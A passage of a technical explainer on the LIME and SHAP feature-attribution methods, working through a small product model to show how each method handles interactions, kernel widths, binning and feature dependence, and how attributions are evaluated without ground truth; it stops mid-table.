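# LIME and SHAP: What They Assume About Linearity, and How Attributions Are Judged Without a Ground Truth

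## What is a feature attribution, and why is there no answer key for it?

A feature attribution method explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number that represents how much it contributed. The best-known methods are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), proposed in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). People hope to use these numbers to catch models that work for the wrong reasons, to find leads for scientific research, or to learn what they would have to change to get a different decision.

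These methods treat a trained model as a function f that takes a list of features and returns a score. Suppose a bank scores loan applications on income, existing debt and years in the current job, and the score is the estimated probability that the applicant repays. One applicant scores 0.45, where a typical applicant scores 0.60. An attribution might assign +0.10 to income, −0.30 to debt and +0.05 to years in the job. This list of signed numbers, one per feature, is the attribution vector. The numbers add up to −0.15, which is the applicant's score minus the typical score. Researchers call this property completeness; Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy.

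The explanation is local because it concerns one applicant and may differ for the next. (A global explanation would describe how the model treats applicants in general.) It is also post-hoc because the method runs after training. LIME and the general form of SHAP are model-agnostic. They need only the model's outputs, so the same procedure works on a neural network or a thousand decision trees.

### Reference values, neighbourhoods and interactions

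A contribution of −0.30 makes sense only relative to some alternative. To find out how debt affected the score, a method has to compare the real application with one without the debt figure, but most models cannot accept a missing value. Methods usually substitute a reference value, or baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists common choices: zero, the population average, a value drawn from the training data, or, for images, a blurred copy. A sample of inputs that supplies such values is called background data. A presence vector of ones and zeros records which features keep their real value, so (1, 0, 1) means that the application keeps its income and job history while the reference value replaces its debt figure.

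The neighbourhood of an input is the set of variants made by altering it in many ways, together with a weight for each variant. In LIME, variants further from the original get less weight.

A very small model is enough to show most of what follows. Let f(x1, x2) = x1·x2, let the input be (2, 3), and let the reference values be (1, 1). Two features can be present or absent in four combinations:

| Features present | Presence vector | Input to the model | Output |
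|---|---|---|---|
| both | (1, 1) | (2, 3) | 6 |
| only x1 | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | 2 |
| only x2 | (0, 1) | (1, 3) | 3 |
| neither | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 |

Between the bottom row and the top row the output rises by 5. How much of that is due to x1? If x2 sits at its reference, moving x1 from 1 to 2 adds 1. If x2 is already at 3, the same move adds 3. Likewise x2 adds either 2 or 4, depending on x1. This dependence is an interaction, and a little algebra isolates it:

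x1·x2 = 1 + (x1 − 1) + (x2 − 1) + (x1 − 1)(x2 − 1)

At (2, 3) the four terms are 1, 1, 2 and 2. The last 2 appears only when both features differ from their references, so it belongs to neither alone. An attribution vector has an entry for x1 and one for x2 but none for the pair, so a method whose attributions must add up to the whole rise of 5 has to assign that 2 to one feature or split it between them. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that one number per feature gives too few degrees of freedom to capture interactions.

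The size of the interaction also depends on the reference. With reference values of (0, 0), the four outputs become 6, 0, 0 and 0, and the entire prediction comes from the interaction. Sarpong and Commey work through the same product at the input (1, 1) using Integrated Gradients, a method that averages the model's slopes along a straight line from the reference to the input. It gives each feature half the credit when the reference is (0, 0), but gives x2 all the credit when the reference is (1, 0). Neither result is wrong, because each compares the prediction with a different reference.

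### Three uses of the word "linear"

Critics often object that LIME and SHAP "assume linearity". The word has at least three meanings in the literature, and the strength of the objection depends on which one the critic means.

One is the linear surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate the complicated one. Lundberg and Lee define a whole class of methods by the form of this surrogate:

g(z) = φ0 + φ1·z1 + … + φM·zM

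Here z is the presence vector, M is the number of features and the φ's are the attributions. LIME and SHAP both belong to this class. The formula restricts g but lets f be any function, which limits how accurately g can match f. In the worked model, three coefficients must fit four outputs. A surrogate that matches the outputs 1, 2 and 3 must predict 4 when both features are present. The model returns 6, and the difference of 2 is the interaction between the features.

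Model linearity is the much stronger assumption that f itself is a weighted sum of its features. Lundberg and Lee list it as an optional shortcut for computing SHAP values. It lets us run the model once on the average input instead of averaging the model's outputs over the background data. The two results are equal when f is a weighted sum, but they usually differ when f is curved. For example, if f(x) = x² and the background values are 0 and 2, the average output is 2, but the output at the average input is 1.

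*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) adds to the confusion by using "Linearity Assumption" to mean that different parts of the input contribute independently of each other. This is a weaker claim about the model than model linearity. The function x1² + x2² satisfies it despite being curved, whereas x1·x2 does not.

Finally, the linearity axiom constrains the attribution method. If a bank averages the scores of two models, the axiom requires the attribution for the averaged score to be the average of the two models' attributions. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) defends the axiom by arguing that an attribution is already "a kind of forced linearization of the function", so it should at least preserve whatever linear structure the function has. Shapley values, the game-theoretic quantities on which SHAP is based,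 satisfy the axiom however nonlinear the model is. In the worked model, the axiom lets us attribute the four terms of the expansion separately and add the results, but it doesn't determine how to divide the term (x1 − 1)(x2 − 1).

Mixing these up leads to bad comparisons. A table in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2023) rates LIME "Incapable" on non-linear decisions and SHAP "Depends on the used model". The paper's reason is that LIME fits a local linear model, but SHAP's explanation has the same linear form, so the reason, if valid, would count against both. Ribeiro and colleagues make no assumption about the model f. They warn only that if it is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

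### Why nobody has the correct answer

No later event shows whether an attribution was correct, whereas a bank can check its predictions about loans once it learns who repaid. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) applies four explanation methods to one positive prediction from a neural network that predicts diabetes, and gets four different answers. Glucose pushed towards the diagnosis under both SHAP and Integrated Gradients, but body mass index counted against it under SHAP and in favour of it under Integrated Gradients. Nothing in the patient's record can show which answer is right.

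Expert annotations don't provide a reliable answer key, because experts mark the features that matter in the world and the model may rely on others. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features responsible for the true label from those that influence the model's output, including any spurious ones.

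A classifier can rely on different words from those a person would consider relevant. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Any sensible annotator would have marked the religious vocabulary, so LIME's explanation would have been graded as wrong even though it exposed the classifier's reliance on irrelevant words.

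Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth*, raise the same objection to test images into which researchers paste an irrelevant object. The researchers expect the object to receive an attribution of zero, which assumes that the network has learned to ignore it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to mark the correct explanation would not need one.

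Human annotations of which features matter can be wrong even when the model is excellent. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure shifts with age, a good model may use age to correct the blood pressure reading. A doctor would leave age off the list of relevant features, even though the model needs it.

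Full access to a model does not provide an answer key. We know everything about the worked model, x1·x2, but there is still no agreed attribution because "contribution" has several meanings. It can mean the local slope, which is how fast the output changes when the feature changes a little. It can also mean the effect of removing the feature, or the feature's share of a total divided among all the features.

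Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues illustrate the difference between slope and effect with two investments. An investor puts $100,000 into x1 and $1,000 into x2, and the final capital is 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. The slopes, 1.05 and 10, are useful for deciding where to put the next dollar, which would add far more in x2. But x1 supplied $105,000 of the final $115,000, so explaining where the existing money came from requires the amount each investment contributed.

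In a linear model like this one, the meanings can be converted into one another. The effect of removing a feature equals its slope times its distance from the reference, and these effects add up to the total. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019) proves that four different attribution methods all return exact Shapley values on a linear model with a zero baseline. On non-linear models, the methods give different results. In the worked model, removing x1 from the full input lowers the output by 3, and removing x2 lowers it by 4. These effects add up to 7, but removing both features lowers the output by only 5, because each removal on its own also removes the interaction, so the sum counts it twice.

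Even for linear models, the correct attribution is disputed. Rawal and colleagues report that benchmarks commonly take a linear model's coefficients as the ground truth for every input. Lundberg and Lee's formula for the same model multiplies each coefficient by the difference between the feature's value and its average. In the investment example, with zero as the reference, x2 ranks first by coefficient but x1 ranks first by effect.

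Researchers can choose a definition of attribution and build an answer key that is valid for that definition. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define a component's true contribution as the drop in output when they remove it, and they construct synthetic data in which removal leaves no artefacts. Under this definition, the key for the worked model would be 3 and 4, which no method whose attributions must add up to 5 could match.

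Haufe and colleagues think the field has mostly avoided choosing. In their view, Ribeiro and colleagues never define which features LIME should highlight, so the algorithm itself becomes the definition of importance. This is a little harsh, since LIME does minimise an explicit error between the surrogate and the model. But a small error shows only that the surrogate fits the model in the chosen neighbourhood, not whether that neighbourhood was the right one to examine.

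### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation's faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning, should be kept separate from its plausibility, or how convincing people find it. Without an answer key, it is easy to judge an explanation by its plausibility. Zhang and colleagues use "objectiveness" to mean how accurately an attribution map reflects the network, as opposed to how much it appeals to viewers.

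An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both, and a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. Jacovi and Goldberg's example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation. Similarly, if a bank's explanation for refusing a loan cites debt when the model was responding to something else, the borrower will contest the wrong thing. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) warns that choosing attribution methods by reputation risks this harm to people who challenge adverse decisions.

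Testing explanations on users does not solve the problem. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when content words are highlighted, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. The example is extreme, but it shows that better decisions do not prove that an explanation is faithful.

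Faithfulness therefore has to be measured indirectly, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that found more than 400 evaluation metrics. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that different measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so the choice of measure partly decides which explanation is judged more faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a judgment of how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or region of inputs, because an explanation simpler than the model must lose some information and will therefore be wrong on some inputs.

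## What does LIME compute, and where does it assume linearity?

LIME makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on each of them, and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs. The regression coefficients are the attributions. LIME assumes linearity only in the regression, but the earlier steps determine what the regression fits.

### The algorithm step by step

Ribeiro and colleagues first divide the input into units that a person can recognise. In text these are words, and in images they are superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. The model itself may use different features, such as word embeddings. The presence vector has one entry per unit, and the original input corresponds to a vector of ones.

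LIME then draws many random presence vectors. The published algorithm randomly picks how many units to keep, then which ones. LIME turns each vector back into a real input by deleting the absent words or greying out the absent superpixels, and records the model's output.

Every altered input z receives a weight that falls with its distance D from the original input x:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

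The kernel width σ controls how fast the weight falls. At a distance of σ the weight is 0.37, and at 2σ it is 0.02. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance for text and Euclidean distance for images.

The explanation is the surrogate g that minimises

Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where z′ is the presence vector of z. The sum measures how badly g imitates the model on the altered inputs, and Ω penalises complexity. In the 2016 paper Ω is infinite for any surrogate with more than K non-zero coefficients, so it acts as a cap on the number of features shown. Trying every set of K features would take too long. LIME instead selects K features with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero, and then fits those K by weighted least squares. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) points out that the Lasso step guarantees nothing about which features it selects,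 so a feature's absence from the explanation does not prove that the model ignores it.

The time LIME takes to explain a prediction depends almost entirely on the model. With 5,000 altered inputs, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining each prediction from an image network took about ten minutes.

### LIME on the worked model

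Two features give only four presence vectors, so we can use all of them instead of sampling at random. If we weight all four equally, each coefficient is the average output with the feature present minus the average output without it. For x1 that is (6 + 2)/2 − (3 + 1)/2 = 2, and for x2 it is (6 + 3)/2 − (2 + 1)/2 = 3. The intercept is 0.5.

| Features present | Model | Surrogate, equal weights | Surrogate, last row given no weight |
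|---|---|---|---|
| both | 6 | 5.5 | 6 |
| only x1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| only x2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3 |
| neither | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Coefficients | | (2, 3) | (3, 4) |

With equal weights the surrogate misses every output by 0.5, because least squares spreads the interaction of 2 evenly over the four rows.

As the weight of the last row shrinks to zero, the surrogate's intercept and two coefficients have only three outputs to fit, and they fit them exactly. The coefficients become 3 and 4, the effects of removing each feature alone. Each effect includes the full interaction, so together they count it twice. All of the error is now in the last row, where the surrogate predicts −1 and the model returns 1.

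LIME's kernel produces coefficients between these two extremes. Let q = exp(−1/σ²) be the weight of an input with one feature removed. Under Euclidean distance between presence vectors, the input with both removed has weight q², and the fit gives

coefficient of x1 = 1 + 2/(1 + q)

coefficient of x2 = 2 + 2/(1 + q)

The leading 1 and 2 are the features' separate effects, and 2/(1 + q) is the credit each receives for the interaction. Each feature gets about half of the interaction when the kernel is very wide (q close to 1) and nearly all of it when the kernel is very narrow (q close to 0). At σ = 1, the coefficients are about 2.46 and 3.46. The kernel width therefore determines how the interaction is credited, and LIME's objective provides no basis for choosing the width.

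### What exactly has to be linear

LIME's surrogate is accurate when the model's output, on altered inputs with appreciable weight, is close to a weighted sum of the presence vector's entries. This condition differs from the common paraphrase "the model is linear near the input".

The worked model is smooth, and very close to (2, 3) it is nearly a plane with slope 3 in x1 and slope 2 in x2. LIME uses no altered inputs that close, because even the nearest one has a whole feature replaced. It ranks x2 first at every kernel width, although x1 has the larger slope.

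Conversely, LIME fits x1² + x2² without error, even though the function is curved everywhere. The four outputs are 13, 5, 10 and 2, and the coefficients are 3 and 8 at any kernel width. A sum of two step functions, one per feature, would also fit exactly despite its jumps. When each feature has a single reference value, the linear surrogate can represent everything except interactions between features.

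Narrowing the kernel therefore need not make the model look more linear. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) explained a random forest trained on a wine dataset and found that every coefficient was zero at a width of 0.1, because almost all the weight sat on the original input and the regression had nothing to compare it with. Changing the width from 0.75 to 100 reordered the features. Their alternative, S-LIME, draws altered inputs from a continuous distribution that tightens around the original as the width shrinks, so for a smooth model the coefficients approach the model's slopes. But a random forest's output is flat between jumps, so S-LIME with a narrow width also returns zeros for it. Continuous sampling doesn't suit text either, because there is no range between a word's presence and its absence.

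LIME's choice of units also limits what it can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned images "retro". No surrogate based on the presence or absence of superpixels can express that rule.

Some models are too non-linear for any linear explanation to be faithful, so Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the surrogate matches the model on the altered inputs and showing the result to the user. The usual measure is R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. R² is worth reporting, but it can look reassuring even when the interaction is large. In the worked model with equal weights, R² is 0.93, although the interaction accounts for 2 of the 5 points of the rise. With reference values of (0, 0), the entire prediction is interaction. LIME then assigns 3 to each feature and predicts 4.5 instead of 6, but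 R² is still 0.67. Giving the last row no weight raises R² to 1, although the interaction is still in the model.

Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, measured the fit on 50,000 separate test points around each input. For a naive Bayes classifier on wine data, LIME's typical error in the predicted probability was 0.009 at a width of 0.1 and 0.652 at the default width. Always predicting 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.5. A least-squares fit should have no more error than a constant on the points it was fitted to, so part of LIME's error probably comes from testing it on different points from those it sampled.

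Other results from Shrestha and colleagues support that reading. LEMON keeps the linear surrogate but samples directly from the region under test, and its error was 47% lower than LIME's on average. When they also replaced the linear surrogate with a piecewise linear one, the reduction rose to 65%, so better sampling removed more of the error than changing the surrogate did.

### How the version for tables differs

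The LIME package's documentation describes a different procedure for tabular data that needs a training set. By default, this procedure splits each numerical feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data.

As Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, the software then picks one of the four bins at random for each feature and draws a value inside it from a truncated bell curve. The presence vector gets a one if the value landed in the same bin as the original and a zero otherwise. For the loan applicant, "debt is present" now means that debt stays in the same quartile, and "absent" means that it falls anywhere in the other three, not at a single reference value.

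The weight depends only on the number m of features that changed bin:

π = exp(−m / (2ν²))

The default width ν is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. This makes the neighbourhood loose, because an altered row that shares no bin with the original still gets a weight of about 0.41, however many features the table has.

Shrestha and colleagues conclude that LIME's default kernel width is not truly local. But Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths, because small ones can shrink the coefficients to zero and a coefficient's sign can change as the width varies. The wide kernel gives steadier coefficients, but they describe how the model behaves over much of the data rather than around one applicant.

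A narrow kernel drives the coefficients to 3 and 4 in the worked model, but to zero in the software, because the software defaults to ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients. The penalty hardly matters with ordinary kernel widths and 5,000 samples, but it dominates the fit once the altered inputs have almost no weight. Lasso, which is central to the published algorithm, is only an option in the package.

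Researchers also change the defaults. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) runs LIME with 200 samples and a width of 0.1, while the original package defaults to 5,000 samples and, for ten features, a width of about 2.4. Results reported for "LIME" in two papers may therefore come from quite different procedures.

LIME's sampling also assumes that features are independent. The software draws each feature separately, so the samples lose the correlations in the training data. For example, a table with columns for age and years in the current job can yield a 20-year-old with thirty years of service. *Regional Explanations* (2026) lists ignoring dependence among LIME's main limitations, along with the difficulty of choosing a width when there are many features.

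### What LIME returns when the model is linear

A linear model is a good test of LIME because its coefficients are known and a linear surrogate should fit it easily. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) worked out what a simplified tabular LIME returns for a linear model as the number of samples grows. Each feature's attribution is proportional to its coefficient in the model, so features the model does not use get zero.

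However, the factor of proportionality varies from feature to feature. In a test of f = 10·x1 − 10·x2 on inputs with ten features, the theoretical coefficients at a width of 1 were about 11.4 for x1 and −4.1 for x2, even though the two slopes have the same size. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient of x2 was zero while that of x1 was not.

This happens because the coefficient compares the feature's weighted average inside the input's bin with its weighted average outside. In the simplified version, the weights depend on actual distance, so the weighted sample is centred between the mean of the data and the input. Narrowing the kernel moves this centre towards the input. If the centre passes the midpoint of the bin on the way, the values on either side of the bin balance at one kernel width. The inside and outside averages are then equal, so the coefficient is zero however steep the model is.

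This cancellation does not carry over to the default software, where the weights depend only on matching bins. Garreau and von Luxburg's later analysis shows that for a linear model the software returns

slope × (mean of the input's own bin − average of the other bins' means)

The attribution does not depend on the kernel width, so no width can cancel a feature, but the number of bins can. Suppose the training values are spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the input is just above zero. With five bins, the bin means are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. The input's own bin has mean 0 and the others average 0, so the attribution is zero. With four bins, the means are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, and the attribution is 3.33 times the slope. In their experiment with ten such features, going from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero.

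Garreau and von Luxburg regard this as a defect, but the zero is partly defensible because Lundberg and Lee's formula for a linear model also gives zero to a feature exactly at its average. The four-bin result is harder to defend. An input just below zero gets −3.33 times the slope, so two nearly identical applicants on either side of the median get attributions with opposite signs.

With binning, two inputs that share all their bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model scores them differently. The surrogate then makes the same prediction for both, so it can't match both scores, and completeness fails.

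### Beyond linear models

Some of the guarantees hold for any bounded model, provided that LIME skips feature selection and takes enough samples. A feature the model doesn't use still gets an attribution of zero, and LIME satisfies the linearity axiom no matter how nonlinear the models are.

For a model that is a product of one function per feature, Garreau and von Luxburg also give an exact formula. In words, a feature's coefficient is

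average output × (own value / average value − 1) / (1 − s)

where "value" means the value of that feature's factor, all averages are weighted, and s is the weighted share of samples in the input's own bin. The worked model fits this form if each feature's two possible values count as two bins. With equal weights the average output is 3, s is 1/2, and x1 has the value 2 against an average of 1.5. The formula gives 3 × (2/1.5 − 1)/(1/2) = 2, as before. It also shows that x1's attribution depends on the average of x2, through the average output.

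Garreau and von Luxburg trained a decision tree on a function of two features that was flat except for a bump. For inputs far from the bump but in the same bin as the bump along one feature, LIME gave that feature a large coefficient, even though the model was flat around those inputs. They expect such artefacts to be less visible with many features, because this kind of alignment is then rarer.

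The theory is simpler for text and images, where removing a feature actually replaces a unit of the input. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) finds that LIME gives meaningful explanations for linear models and simple decision trees. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) shows that for a linear image model, a superpixel's attribution is the sum, over its pixels, of the model's coefficient times the difference between the pixel and its replacement. The kernel width doesn't affect this attribution because the model is exactly linear in the presence vector.

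LIME's values depend on what replaces a superpixel. By default the image software uses the superpixel's average colour, which leaves a uniformly coloured patch unchanged. LIME then gives the patch a value near zero even if the model relies on it heavily.

Garreau and Mardaoui also studied a detector that returns 1 only if every pixel of a shape is bright, and 0 otherwise. When the shape lies within one superpixel, LIME gives that superpixel 1 and all others 0. When the shape spans p superpixels and the kernel is wide, each of them gets about 1/2^(p−1). When p is 5, each gets about 1/16, so the five attributions sum to about 5/16, even though blacking out any one of those superpixels would change the output from 1 to 0.

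They compared LIME with Integrated Gradients on real networks, summing the Integrated Gradients attributions over the superpixels LIME used. The two methods agree on linear models, so the overlap between their top-five lists of superpixels roughly indicates how far a network departs from linearity between the image and its replacement. Overlap is the number of superpixels in both lists divided by the number in either list. It was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer, 0.71 for one with twelve layers, and 0.35 for InceptionV3, a large image classifier, for which random choice would score about 0.05.

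## What does SHAP compute, and which steps assume linearity or independence?

SHAP gives each feature its Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's payout among its players. In SHAP, the features are the players and the prediction is the payout. This division works for any model, including nonlinear ones. The assumptions of linearity and independence enter when software estimates what the model would return when only some of the features are known.

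### The Shapley formula on the worked model

Start with no features present and let them join one at a time. A feature's contribution is the change in output when it joins, and its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. For M features,

φi = Σ |S|!·(M − |S| − 1)! / M! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i. The value function v gives the output when only the features in S are present.

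The two features in the worked model can be added in either order. Adding x1 first raises the output from 1 to 2, and adding x2 then raises it to 6, so x1 contributes 1 and x2 contributes 4. Adding x2 first raises the output from 1 to 3, and adding x1 then raises it to 6, so x1 contributes 3 and x2 contributes 2. The average contributions are 2 for x1 and 3 for x2, which add up to the total rise of 5. Each average equals the feature's separate effect plus half of the interaction.

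With reference values of (0, 0), whichever feature joins first adds nothing and the second adds 6, so each gets 3. More generally, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, prove that when a model multiplies independent features centred on zero, each feature gets an equal share of the output. An even split is defensible, since neither feature produces anything alone, but it hides the difference in their sizes. At the input (600, 0.01), each feature would still get 3.

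### Three properties and a uniqueness theorem

Lundberg and Lee justify Shapley values with three properties. Local accuracy is the same as completeness. Missingness requires that any feature already absent from the input get zero attribution. Consistency requires that if a feature adds at least as much in a second model as in the first, whichever other features are present, its attribution is no smaller in the second. According to their theorem, among methods whose surrogate is linear in the presence vector, only Shapley values have all three properties.

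LIME lacks the first property. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) found in their experiments that it systematically fails to reproduce the prediction it explains.

The theorem as published is missing an axiom. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that a rule that always adds features in one fixed order also has all three properties. In the worked model, always adding x1 first gives attributions of 1 and 4. To exclude such rules, the theorem also needs symmetry, which requires equal attributions for features that play interchangeable roles. Lundberg and Lee had thought symmetry redundant.

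Even the repaired theorem takes the value function as given, and Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the many possible value functions make the uniqueness claim meaningless. They prove a narrower result, that with one fixed reference input, as in the worked model, Shapley values are the only method that satisfies a longer list of axioms. But Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies a slightly different list, so uniqueness doesn't settle which method to use. For (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1), with reference (0, 0), Shapley values divide the output of 216 into 170 and 46, while Integrated Gradients divides it into 180 and 36, in proportion to the inputs.

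Lundberg and Lee also compared SHAP with the way people assign credit. They described a sickness score that is 2 with both fever and cough, 5 with only one of them and 0 with neither. They then asked 30 people to explain a score of 2. SHAP gives each symptom a credit of 1. Their answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the other methods tested. This is evidence of plausibility, because people found the division natural.

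### Why KernelSHAP fits a linear regression

With M features there are 2^M sets to evaluate. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, put the practical limit for exact calculation at about ten features. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's model-agnostic algorithm, gets around this with a weighted linear regression on presence vectors. It looks like LIME, but the weights come from a formula:

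π(z) = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) · k · (M − k)]

Here k is the number of features present in z, and C(M, k) is the number of presence vectors with k ones. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or M, so the surrogate must match the model exactly when no features are present and when all of them are. Lundberg and Lee prove that the regression coefficients under these weights are the Shapley values.

In the worked model, the infinite weights fix the intercept at 1 and make the coefficients add up to 5. The other two rows have equal weight, so the regression minimises

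(2 − 1 − φ1)² + (3 − 1 − φ2)²

subject to φ1 + φ2 = 5. The solution is φ1 = 2 and φ2 = 3. This surrogate predicts 3 where the model returns 2, and 4 where it returns 3. Its total squared error is 2, twice that of LIME's equal-weight fit, yet its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. A poor fit therefore doesn't count against KernelSHAP as a calculation. The regression is a device for computing an average over orders, much as one can find the mean of some numbers by fitting a constant to them, and it would give the same coefficients if nobody ever used the surrogate to predict anything.

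The weights also show that KernelSHAP does not specifically describe the model's behaviour close to the input. With ten features, a presence vector with one or nine features removed gets a weight of 0.1, while a vector with five removed gets about 0.0014. LIME's weights only fall as more features are removed. According to Aas and colleagues, SHAP explains how a prediction differs from the average over everyone, whereas LIME explains how it differs from an average over similar cases.

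For larger M, KernelSHAP samples presence vectors in proportion to their weights, which adds random error but no assumption about the model. In Lundberg and Lee's tests on decision trees, the regression reached similar accuracy with fewer model runs than direct sampling of the Shapley formula.

### Three ways to fill in a missing feature

The formula needs a value for v(S) even when some features are missing. Lundberg and Lee define it as a conditional average and then offer two optional simplifications:

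1. Average the model's output over inputs that share the known values: E[f(z) | z_S].
2. Assume that the features are independent. The missing features then keep their usual distribution, whatever the known values are.
3. Assume also that the model is linear. One run with the missing features at their means then replaces the average over many runs.

The third step's failure is the easiest to see. For f(z) = z² with background values of 0 and 2, the average output is 2, but the output at the average input is 1. At z = 3, the feature's attribution is therefore 9 − 2 = 7 without the third step and 9 − 1 = 8 with it. There is only one feature, so the difference can't come from dependence between features. Anyone who gives KernelSHAP a single row of averages as its background data takes this step, perhaps without noticing.

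The model x1·x2 with two background rows, (0, 0) and (2, 2), illustrates the second step. The outputs are 0 and 4, so the mean output is 2. Mixing the two columns independently adds the rows (0, 2) and (2, 0), with all four rows equally likely, and the mean output falls to 1. The attributions must add up to the prediction minus this mean, so for the input (2, 3), where the prediction is 6, they total 4 with the original rows and 5 with the mixed rows.

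KernelSHAP's usual procedure falls between the two. Kumar and colleagues explain that it draws all missing features jointly, which preserves the dependence among them but ignores their dependence on the known features. When both features are missing, it uses whole rows, and the average output is 2. When x1 is known, it pairs x1 = 2 with x2 = 0 and x2 = 2, and the average is again 2. When x2 is known, the average is 3.

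| Treatment of missing features | Neither known | x1 known | x2 known | Attributions at (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw missing values jointly | 2 | 2 | 3 | (1.5, 2.5) |
| Mix every column independently | 1 | 2 | 3 | (2, 3) |
| Use the means (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | (2, 3) |

The last two rows agree because x1·x2 is linear in each feature when the other is fixed, so the third step is harmless for this model once the columns are independent. The table omits conditional averages because no background row has x2 = 3. Computing them would first require modeling how x1 behaves when x2 takes a value outside the data.

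### What Linear SHAP, Deep SHAP and TreeSHAP assume

Linear SHAP applies to models that are weighted sums of their features. Each attribution is the feature's coefficient times the feature's value minus its mean. Lundberg and Lee give the model's intercept as the base value, but the base value and attributions add up to the prediction only if the base value also includes each coefficient times its feature's mean, as in Aas and colleagues' version. The third step is exact for these models, so independence matters only if the goal is conditional averages.

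*RelShap* (2026) considers the linear model αx1 + βx2, where x1 determines x2 and the mean of x2 is 2.5. Averages that ignore this relation give x2 an attribution of β(x2 − 2.5). If the averages account for the fact that knowing x1 also reveals x2, half of that amount moves to x1. With β = 2 and x2 = 3.5, x2's attribution drops from 2 to 1, even though the model is linear in both calculations.

Deep SHAP makes a stronger approximation. It computes Shapley values for small components of a neural network and combines them with a chain rule, as if each component were linear. It builds on DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference input backwards through the network. Deep SHAP also assumes independent inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi show that its attributions can depend on how the network arranges a calculation. With all inputs at 1 and all references at 0, computing x1·x2·x3 as (x1·x2)·x3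 gives attributions of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, while x1·(x2·x3) gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The Shapley values for the whole function are 1/3 each.

TreeSHAP, which works on decision trees and tree ensembles, doesn't assume a linear model. Its original version estimates conditional averages from the number of training rows that reached each leaf. This accounts for some dependence between features, but the tree holds no information about features it never uses, so this version can't give them credit, as Kumar and colleagues note. A later version ignores the dependence between known and missing features, as KernelSHAP does. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases use this later version by default. "TreeSHAP" in a paper's methods section may therefore refer to either of two quantities.

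| Algorithm | Ignores dependence between known and missing features? | Treats the model as linear? |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | yes | no, unless the background is one row of means |
| Linear SHAP | yes | yes, and it is |
| Deep SHAP | yes | yes, when combining components |
| TreeSHAP, original | partly | no |
| TreeSHAP, recent default | yes | no |

### The dispute over dependent features

Researchers call the averages that ignore dependence marginal or interventional, and they disagree about whether these averages approximate conditional ones or are the better definition. Suppose the data contain only the rows (0, 0) and (2, 2), and compare the models x1·x2 and x1². Both return 0 on the first row and 4 on the second. For each model, SHAP divides 2 points between the features at (2, 2).

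| Model | Interventional attributions | Conditional attributions |
|---|---|---|
| x1·x2 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
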